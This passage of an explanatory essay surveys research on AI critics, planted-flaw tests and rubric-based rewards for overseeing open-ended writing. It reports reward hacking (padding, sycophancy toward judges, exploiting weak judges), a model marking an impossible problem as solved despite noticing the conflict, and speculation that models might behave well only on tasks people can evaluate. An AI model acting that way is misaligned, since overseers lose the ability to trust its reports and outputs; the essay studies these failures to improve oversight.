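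A critique can also persuade a contractor that a good answer is bad. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, so there was no record to check the contractors' verdicts against. A better experiment would use the same answers for every group and give one group plausible but false critiques. If contractors lowered 20% of ratings after reading false critiques, a figure of 24% for real ones would mean little, but if they lowered only 2%, the same figure would be strong evidence that the critic had found real problems.

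The experiment suggests a way to save an overseer's time. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, they were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones. An overseer with time to check 50 briefings out of 1,000 could choose most of them this way and a few at random to see what the critic misses.

### Planting flaws in prose

An overseer can easily plant a factual error in prose, for example by changing a cost of 240,000 pounds to 420,000 in a sound briefing, and then see whether the critic reports it. The overseer can also give the critic the original briefing as a control. If the critic objects to the cost in both versions, it hasn't found the planted error.

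Planting a contradiction in a story takes more care. To build the plot-hole benchmark FlawedFictions, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025, *Finding Flawed Fictions*) had a model list facts from a story's first act and rate how much each mattered to the plot. They altered only facts of middling importance, since changing a trivial one might contradict nothing and changing a central one could make the story nonsensical. A model then judged five times whether the marked lines contradicted the opening, and they kept a story only if the model found a contradiction at least four times.

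At least three people then checked each story that passed the model's filter. Most readers found the planted contradiction convincing in 207 of about 300 stories, or roughly 70%. One reason the others failed may be that contradictions in fiction often depend on background beliefs. If a story says a sailor can't swim and later has him swim ashore, that is a contradiction only if we assume he hasn't learned in between.

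The critic also had to identify the conflicting sentences. If it only had to say whether a story had a plot hole, it could be right half the time by guessing, or it could infer the answer from signs that a model had rewritten part of the text.

An overseer can plant an omission by deleting something the council asked for, such as the shopkeepers' objection. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment with flaws planted in written reasoning. People and models both found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, probably because those leave something on the page to notice. Models prompted to look for omissions caught more of them but also raised more false alarms about sound reasoning.

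Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI review system by having a model plant 783 flaws from five categories in 120 published papers. Two people then judged whether each flaw in a sample of 35 deserved a mention in peer review.

| Category | Share of all planted flaws that the system found | Planted flaws in the sample that both people considered valid |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, such as an error in a proof | 76% | 6 of 7 |
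| Evaluations, such as a missing comparison | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Story, such as a claim the evidence doesn't support | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation, such as unclear organisation | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance, such as an overstated contribution | 45% | 3 of 7 |

Both people dismissed nine of the 35 flaws as too minor to mention, and they disagreed about four. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the planted flaws in presentation weren't worth reporting. If only 43% of the presentation flaws (3 of 7) were valid, a system that found 57% of them must have reported some that weren't. It would score points on the benchmark for these nitpicks, and a more sensible critic that ignored them would score lower.

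### Changing style without making it worse

Style is easy to change on purpose. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers rewrote research ideas in different styles. People compared 320 pairs of originals and rewrites and confirmed that the scientific content was mostly unchanged. But this kind of check can't show that either style is worse.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, weakened five well-known literary passages in several ways, including simplifying their vocabulary, flattening their rhythm and removing imagery. He then had DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, score each version out of 10. Making the voice more generic lowered a Virginia Woolf passage's score by 5.7 points, but a George Orwell passage's by only 0.4. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points.

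Judging by the model's scores, the same type of edit can therefore badly damage one text and barely harm another. This fits Sibley's argument that no list of plain features guarantees an aesthetic quality. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would agree with the scores. DeepSeek R1 had also recognised both authors' work in an earlier test, so it may have lowered scores for departures from a famous text as well as for poor style.

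If an overseer plants "breathed new life into a tired street" in a plain briefing for a council and the critic doesn't object, the critic may have missed a cliché, or it may find the phrase lively, as some editors would. Training the critic to report the phrase would teach it the overseer's taste, which is useful only if the council shares that taste.

Planted flaws in style would be more convincing if the overseer first tested them on readers. Councillors could compare the original and edited briefings without knowing which is which, and the overseer could keep only the edits that nearly all of them dislike. The critic's score would measure how well the critic predicts those councillors' reactions. This filter would remove most disputed choices of style from the test, so a high score would be little evidence of how the critic handles them.

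Training on planted flaws can narrow what a critic looks for, even in code. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If an overseer plants only wrong figures, a critic trained on them may learn to check figures and ignore weak arguments.

### Errors marked by experts

Alternatively, experts can mark the flaws already in a text. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to collect flawed answers to hard questions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Each answer sets out its reasoning at length, so a critic has to find the mistake and not just reject the conclusion.

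According to the longer version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a model drafted 198 wrong solutions to the science questions, and experts, most with doctorates, revised 165 of them. The mistakes had to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet, but each solution needed a clear first error that other experts would recognise.

Two doctors separately read model-written arguments about surgery and marked sentences that were illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. At least one doctor objected to 1,077 of the 2,383 sentences. Both objected to 598 of these, and only one objected to the other 479 (44%). Some of those 479 objections may point to real errors that the other doctor missed, and others may be mistaken or petty. An overseer with only one expert couldn't tell which objections a second expert would share.

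One reviewer rejected both possible answers to 18 of the 48 Lojban questions because the answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. So even a complaint about grammar can depend on a standard that experts dispute.

When Recchia and colleagues tested models, they left out sentences on which the experts disagreed. This is reasonable, because those sentences have no agreed answer to score against. But the results therefore describe how well models handle clear cases, while an overseer also has to deal with unclear ones.

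### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A reader can sense that a paragraph is poor without being able to say why. A model can likewise score a draft as flawed but write a critique that misses the flaw. Such a critic isn't much help to an overseer, who can check an explanation but not a bare score.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws its critiques reveal. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they picked the summary that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers picked the summary with the less severe flaw. If the first method chose better summaries, the model's scores contained information that its critiques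 didn't.

For example, a model might assign an 80% chance of a flaw to a briefing with the wrong cost and a 30% chance to a correct one. An overseer using these scores would choose the correct briefing. But if the model's critiques mentioned only a comma in the first briefing and a more serious flaw in the second, an overseer relying on them would choose the briefing with the wrong cost.

Scores worked better than critiques for summaries, and the gap was about as large in big models as in small ones. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Scores did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text.

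A gap doesn't prove that a model has identified a flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might give a summary a low score because it recognises the style of a person whose summaries often have flaws. The people who judged which summaries were better may also have missed flaws.

McAleese and colleagues found a case of the opposite when they trained separate models to say whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a model to give yes-or-no verdicts doesn't draw out all of its knowledge. Their result shows that a critique can catch a flaw that a score misses, but their test differs too much from the 2022 test to show that the gap has closed.

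Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 more directly, asking them whether a solution was flawed and, if so, where the error was. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error that experts had marked in 69% of the flawed solutions.

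Part of the remaining 31% may come from disagreement about which error comes first. Even when OpenAI's o3 saw the correct solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the experts' only 79% of the time. Another model judged whether two descriptions matched, and it could also have made mistakes.

Flaws in an argument are harder to spot when its conclusion is correct. In one test, models criticised arguments about whether a program worked. In 77% of cases where the argument reached the wrong conclusion, the best model found the problem that experts had described. This fell to 40% when the argument reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. For human programmers, the figures were 60% and 26%. Similarly, if a city does need cycle lanes, a critic might overlook that one street is poor evidence for that conclusion.

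Newer models can also explain a flaw correctly and then fail to act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes tests in which some problems contained an impossible fact. In one, a beam rested on a bed that could push it up but couldn't hold it down. By calculation, one end should have lifted off, but the problem included a gauge reading that contradicted this. GPT-6 Astra explained the conflict and reported that it couldn't solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the conflict but marked the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the beam hadn't lifted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it in its calculation.

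An overseer who checked only whether each problem was marked as solved would miss Fable 5.1's correct objection. Similarly, the stage of the AAAI review system that examined significance found 53% of the planted significance flaws, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. Keeping the critic's notes lets an overseer recover some of what the final version leaves out, but it also means more reading.

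The reasons a model gives for a score may also differ from what determined it. Moëll found that DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of literary passages, but simplifying the vocabulary barely affected its scores. An overseer should therefore check a critic's explanation against the draft and not assume it accounts for the score.

If a critic gives a briefing a low score but can't name a flaw, the overseer has a reason to reread the briefing but not to mark it down. The overseer can have the critic score the briefing again with a different paragraph removed each time. If the score rises sharply when one paragraph is missing, the overseer can start by checking that paragraph. The cause may be a false figure, a weak argument or a phrase that the critic learned to penalize in training.

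## Can rubrics turn questions of quality into checks?

When a critic gives a briefing a low score without naming a flaw, the overseer has to guess why. A rubric lists the possible reasons in advance as weighted criteria. Developers now train models on rubric scores because they want a reward for open-ended writing that works as well as tests do for code.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method on medical and scientific questions:

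1. A language model reads a reference answer to the question and writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good answer.
2. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
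6. The training algorithm makes answers that beat the average of the 16 more likely, and the rest less likely.

The formula is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Training on verifiable rewards is the special case where the rubric has a single criterion, such as whether the final answer is correct. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score out of ten, which worked slightly better than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

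They compared this version with training on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. This version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the advantage was 7%.

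A further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. Training on an overall mark with neither gave a score of 23.9%. Adding only a rubric raised the score to 32.0%, adding only a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and using a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics by human experts did about as well, at 34.8%. The quality of a rubric therefore depends very much on having something reliable to base it on, such as the source document for a council briefing.

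### Checks and disguised judgments

Splitting quality into yes-or-no questions doesn't turn the answers into matters of fact. "Does the briefing give the cost as 240,000 pounds?" and "Is the briefing well written?" both take a yes or a no, but a grader can check only the first against the source document. The second still requires judgment, which the rubric leaves to a model.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, lists verifiability as a defining property of rubrics. It means that different evaluators can apply each criterion independently and get the same result. A criterion can meet this definition without being checkable in the sense used here. For example, two models may agree that a story has a clear plot because they learned similar tastes from similar texts.

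Some systems handle the two kinds of criterion separately. In Jia, Yang and colleagues' *Open Rubric System* (2026), a program checks things like word count and format. For qualities such as creativity, a model compares two responses on each criterion and gives a score from −2 to 2, so neither response needs an absolute rating.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, a grading model finds the relevant value in the response and a program compares it with the correct value. The grading model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy it, or the image, because it might fill in something the response left out. These precautions reduced the number of failed responses that got credit. A judge of briefings could make the same mistake if it read the source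 document and credited the draft with a fact that appears only in the source.

*Autorubric* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judging 100 artificial chatbot conversations, matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. This comparison favours factual accuracy, which had a yes-or-no answer while the others had several levels. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives credit for near misses, the judge did well on naturalness, scoring 0.72. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the reference labels.

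A fairer comparison uses only yes-or-no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged AI-written research reports on the same 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. More disagreement about analysis is to be expected, but deciding whether a report goes into depth also takes judgment.

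Graders can make errors even when the criteria are narrow. On chemistry exam answers that people had graded, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no decisions, and on 80.7% when first given five graded examples.

### What the weights decide

Suppose the council's rubric has six criteria. One draft of the cycle-lane briefing has no factual errors but is dull and badly argued. Another is well argued and well written but gives the wrong cost.

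| Criterion | Weight | Dull draft | Draft with the wrong cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct cost | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the correct accident figures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Doesn't contradict itself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Includes the shopkeepers' objection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Draws a sound conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Is well written | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 12 |

The draft with the wrong cost wins by 12/15 to 11/15, and training would make drafts like it more likely. If the council doubles the weights of the four checkable criteria, the total becomes 26 and the dull draft wins by 22/26 to 20/26.

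The order flips if the council multiplies those four weights by more than 4/3. The drafts differ only in that one has the right cost, worth 3 points, while the other has a sound conclusion and good prose, worth 4 together. No document shows whether the right cost is worth more than the other two combined, but the rubric makes the choice visible. A councillor can object to the numbers 3 and 4, whereas a reward model trained on preferences has no such numbers to inspect.

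Yu and colleagues limit how far one criterion can make up for another by giving no reward to a response that clearly fails any essential criterion. If the correct cost were essential, the well-written draft would score 0 and the dull one would still score 11/15. If a sound conclusion were essential too, both would score 0. But when every draft scores 0, the training algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another.

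Weights also matter less as the writer improves. The algorithm learns from differences between drafts of the same briefing, so once all 16 drafts have the right cost, that criterion no longer affects training, whatever its weight. If all of them also have the right accident figures, include the objection and avoid contradictions, their scores differ only on the conclusion and the prose. Training that began mostly with checks would then depend on a model's judgment, and many reward models do little better than chance at judging style.

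### Rubrics for scripts and stories

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace criteria that every draft already meets. They trained a small model to write video scripts while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared the current drafts and wrote new criteria. In one version the new criteria rewarded a desirable quality, and in another they penalised a flaw that GPT-5.4 had identified in the drafts.

On 596 new requests, scripts averaged 63.7 out of 100 before training and 72.0 after training with a fixed rubric for each request. Replacing criteria raised the average to 74.0 when the new ones described desirable qualities and to 75.8 when they described flaws. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the scripts, but people who compared scripts without knowing their origin also preferred the flaw-based version. A criterion that describes a flaw is close to a critique, because it identifies what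 is wrong and leaves the writer to decide how to fix it.

The best human evidence comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write short stories. A frozen copy of the same model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, so the model being trained couldn't optimize for any single criterion for long.

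Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If there were no ties, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.53, so the annotators saw a real improvement but often differed about particular stories. Three model judges also preferred the trained model's stories, GPT-5.2 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%.

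Training on criteria that need judgment can therefore produce stories that people like better. How far this extends is unclear, because the model started out weak. Even after training, it won only 27.9% of its comparisons with Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family.

Claude Opus 4.5 also scored the stories on a rubric, and the trained model did slightly worse than the original, with 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8. The same judge preferred the trained model's stories when it compared them directly, so adding up scores on separate criteria doesn't always give the same result as judging the stories as a whole.

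Comparisons were also more useful for stories than for medical advice. When the researchers replaced them with absolute scores, the share of stories that beat the original model's fell from 73.9% to 55.7% on one benchmark. On HealthBench, the same change only reduced the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give a meaningful absolute score when a criterion is easy to verify, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. The clarity of a plot is harder to score this way.

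### Letting a critic choose what to check

A rubric for a biography would need a separate criterion for every fact that might be wrong. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a critic that reads the draft and names one fact it predicts is false. An outside tool then checks that fact against Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the fact is false, and the writer gets it if the fact is true. The critic therefore learns where the writer tends to go wrong, and the writer learns to make fewer mistakes there.

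Training with a critic raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9% and needed 77,000 checks. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000. The tool that checked facts during training also graded the final biographies, which were about people who hadn't appeared in training.

Wu and colleagues then varied the set-up with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

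| Set-up | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic trained, but random verdicts on its claims | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Real checks, but the critic never changes | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Real checks, and the critic learns too | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The unchanging critic produced the highest share of correct facts, so an overseer who looked only at that percentage would have wrongly picked it. The writer achieved that share partly by leaving facts out. With a critic that kept learning, the biographies contained more correct facts than before training and less than half as many false ones.

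The biographies got slightly worse with random verdicts, so the method depends on the outside check as well as on the critic. For the cycle-lane briefing, the critic could name the cost as the most likely error, and a tool could check it against the source document. If the critic named the weak conclusion or the dull opening, the tool would have nothing to check it against. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to extend to stories, but it would need a reliable way to settle each complaint, which is plausible for plot contradictions but much less so for lifeless characters.

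### Judging a critique by the revision

Another way to test a critique is to let the writer act on it and see whether the draft improves. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics with a reward based on this test, called TAISCORE. A judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that aspect of the draft improved, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

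Every condition below uses the same model to revise the same drafts, which averaged 72.3 out of 100 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the writer | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |
| Comments from gpt-oss-120B, without training | +1.49 |
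| Comments from the trained critic, a much smaller model | +2.78 |

The writer improved its drafts by 0.97 points with no critique, so about a third of the improvement seen with the trained critic would have happened anyway. Most of the rest depended on comments specific to the draft being revised. An overseer who credits a critic with every improvement that follows its comments will overestimate the critic.

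Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but didn't help much more. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion raised the judge's rating of the critiques by 0.10 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, but the revisions improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more. Using a larger model to revise from the same critiques added 0.31 to 0.56 points.

One of their examples is a story about martial arts and calligraphy. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the writer made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated that critique higher, but the writer followed only scattered parts of it.

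Kim and colleagues also used the revised drafts to train the writer. On 50 prompts, three students compared a writer trained with TAISCORE's critic against one trained with gpt-oss-120B's comments. The majority preferred the TAISCORE version on 35 prompts and the gpt-oss-120B version on seven, with seven ties and one prompt without a majority.

This reward offers a rough way to test complaints about style. The editors who can't agree about "game-changer" could ask councillors whether they prefer the briefing without it. But TAISCORE's judge is a model, so the reward again depends on that model's taste. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 critiques and revisions. When each model had a preference between two critiques of the same draft, they agreed 77.9% of the time.

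A more serious problem for oversight is that the reward favours criticism of flaws the writer can fix. Suppose the change in police records means that the accident figures can't support any conclusion about the cycle lane. A critic that points this out may get a low score, because no rewrite can supply the missing evidence. A critic that asks for a livelier opening may score higher, because the writer can easily provide one, even though the problem with the records matters far more to the council. TAISCORE is therefore better suited to training critics that help writers improve their drafts than critics that check whether the conclusions are sound.

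### When only the checked part improves

Training on a rubric can raise the score while making the writing worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose a briefing's quality has a checked part, such as its figures, and an unchecked part, such as how well it explains them. We can measure each in standard deviations from the writer's average and call the correlation between them r. If the two parts are jointly normal (they follow bell curves and are linearly related), a draft x standard deviations above average on the checked part will typically be r × x standard deviations above average on the unchecked part.

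The best of 16 random drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the overseer picks the draft that does best on the checked part, then

expected change in the unchecked part = 1.77 × r

When r is 0.3, the explanation improves by 0.53 standard deviations, perhaps because writers who are careful with figures also explain them well. When r is −0.2, the explanation gets worse by 0.35 standard deviations, which could happen in a short briefing, where each extra figure leaves less room for explanation.

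The whole briefing can still improve when the correlation is negative. If both parts count equally, the gain of 1.77 is much larger than the loss of 0.35. With r at −0.2, picking the best draft on the checked part makes the briefing worse overall only if the unchecked part counts more than five times as much.

But this calculation covers only choosing among drafts that the model already produces. Training changes the model, which can also change the correlation. A model might at first meet more criteria by writing better answers, and later by adding a sentence for every criterion it can guess. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2023 study of reward models by Gao and colleagues, where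 training against one reward model past a certain point lowered the score from another that stood in for true quality.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate reward hacking that exploits the judge's mistakes from reward hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

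With the weak judge, many of the gains weren't real. Among criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%. The judges made similar kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met half of a two-part criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. A weak judge might, for example, decide that "some concerns among traders" covers the shopkeepers' objection.

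Models also learn to flatter a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks found in earlier studies. Its researchers give a judge a known bias and study how the model in training learns to exploit it, much as others plant errors in a text to test a critic.

Gaps in the rubric remained a problem even with a stronger judge. After the model was trained with that judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The panel's ratings on seven-point scales changed as follows.

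| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is consistent with the model padding its answers to collect points, but the researchers didn't test that explanation by changing the rubrics' weights. No people compared the answers, so some of the drop in overall quality may reflect a bias against long answers that the three judge models share.

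Factual correctness fell even though factual errors can be checked. The rubrics gave little weight to checking for them. The council's rubric has the same gap. A briefing with a false claim about bus delays could meet all six criteria and score 15/15. A critic that reads the draft could still report the false claim.

Rubric training doesn't always lead to padding. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric*, a model's answers became a third shorter after it was trained to follow detailed instructions. The model's rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, with the largest gains on style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some criteria about facts. When a different model judged fresh answers, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

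One proposed remedy, *RubricArmor*, repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Another, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric changes between steps. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this with stories, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. Dropping criteria at random also can't add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for false claims about buses.

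### How much error can training tolerate?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about imperfect judges. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges, then had three leading models grade the results. The judge that agreed best with these graders didn't always produce the best model. On one set of medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with the graders more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but a model trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

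Cheap judges often did well. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best judge available, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the leading models' would have. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, so this comparison somewhat overstates how well it did. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, when one existed, gave an average gap of 2.7 points, but the gap was 6.2 points on one set of medical tasks.

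Training also failed outright in some cases. With one weak judge, the smallest model ended up well below its score before training. Qwen3-8B did badly when it served as its own judge, even though it agreed with the graders about as well as some successful judges did.

A calculation suggests why some errors do little harm. Suppose the judge gets the cost criterion wrong 10% of the time at random. A draft with the correct cost then earns 2.7 of the 3 points on average, and a draft with the wrong cost earns 0.3. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.4 but still favours the correct draft, so training goes in the right direction, though more slowly. At a 50% error rate the difference disappears, as it did with Wu and colleagues' random verdicts.

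Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the judge accepts any cost that looks precise, such as 412,637 pounds, the writer can learn to invent precise figures, and more training will make the habit worse. This may be why Mahmoud and colleagues saw a weak judge exploited so heavily while Plesner and colleagues found that cheap judges often worked. But Plesner and colleagues didn't test which errors caused harm, so this explanation is a guess.

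The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Plesner and colleagues' graders used the same kind of rubric as the judges in training, so neither group would have caught a flaw that the rubric didn't cover. Their results show that training can work despite many mistakes in applying a rubric, but not what happens when the rubric is incomplete. An overseer could find out by using some of the money saved by choosing a cheap judge to pay readers to compare old and new drafts without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score keeps rising while these readers increasingly prefer the old drafts, the overseer should stop training and find out what the rubric leaves out.

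## Can oversight by critique work beyond code and mathematics?

A critic can report a flaw that no rubric anticipated, so critiques seem well suited to open-ended work, as long as people can tell which critiques are right. Researchers disagree about how often people can tell without tests or proofs. They disagree most about AI safety research, which developers have begun to hand over to models.

### What tests and proofs settle

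A programmer can run a piece of code, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and a reader can click on a link to confirm that the page exists. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists these as tasks where checking takes less effort than doing the work. But these checks cover only part of what matters. A program that calculates percentage decreases can pass a test in which accidents fall from 40 to 30, then crash when the first number is zero. It can also pass every test and still be too tangled for another programmer to change. Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended and decide whether the result is interesting. A link may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

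Research mixes both kinds of question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, study how AI might take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. One of their examples is automated red teaming, where one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour. Someone still has to choose which behaviours to look for and decide what a transcript shows, although the task looks crisp because software can run it.

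Writing differs from code and mathematics only in degree. Anyone with the source can check a cost figure in a briefing as reliably as a program's output, and the elegance of a proof is as much a matter of taste as the elegance of a paragraph. But correctness is usually most of what a proof needs, while a briefing with correct figures can still be useless.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees which solutions are good, checking takes seconds, people can check many solutions at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank. A critique mainly makes checking faster, and it can't make councillors agree on what a good briefing is.

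### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

A programmer told that line 12 fails on a certain input can check by running the code on that input, which takes much less work than finding the bug. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Leike (2023) treats this as an instance of a general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build.

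The phone example suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. Shoppers are the authority on which phone they prefer, but they can't tell in the shop whether the battery will fail after a year. Councillors likewise know which briefing they would rather read, but not whether the cost figure in it is correct.

Leike mentioned cryptography as an exception, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Writing is another, because checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

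Leike extended the principle to research by sorting the tasks in recursive reward modeling into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks unaided, but at each higher level they need help from an assistant from the level below. Level two would include alignment research with no flaws that people could confirm once pointed out. Level three would include research that nobody can refute using level-two research. He hoped that reaching level two would be enough to make a lot of useful work possible.

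He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, its best researchers would be in trouble anyway, because they could convince only people who had already had the same ideas. This is a good reason to think evaluation is easier in general. But scientists also convince each other through years of follow-up experiments, so his argument doesn't show that a reader can judge a paper in an afternoon.

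Leike admitted that he didn't know how people would recognise which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust their assistant. He said a model might recognise the level better than people do, and behave well only on tasks that people can evaluate. In his view, models would also have an incentive to write alignment proposals that look good but contain a fundamental flaw.

A critic can be useful without catching every flaw. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, critiques helped people find more of the planted flaws. CriticGPT also seemed to help with answers that weren't about code. If a critic catches the wrong cost in the cycle-lane briefing, the council gets the right cost even if the critic misses the weak conclusion.

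Partial checking can still mislead an overseer about the errors that remain. Suppose a long report has ten errors. Readers would confirm six of them if someone pointed them out, but would wrongly dismiss any critique of the other four. A critic finds five of the six, and the writer corrects them. Five errors remain, and readers would dismiss critiques of four of them, so the share of errors they would fail to recognize has risen from 40% to 80%. Another round of review can confirm at most one more error, and readers may wrongly conclude that the report has almost none left.

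### Errors that people don't recognise

Bowkis and colleagues argue against relying on human judgment because it can be systematically wrong. They separate fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria, by how well people judge them. Identifying a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are reliable even though they can't state the rule they use. A task is hard to supervise if people make systematic errors in judging it. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

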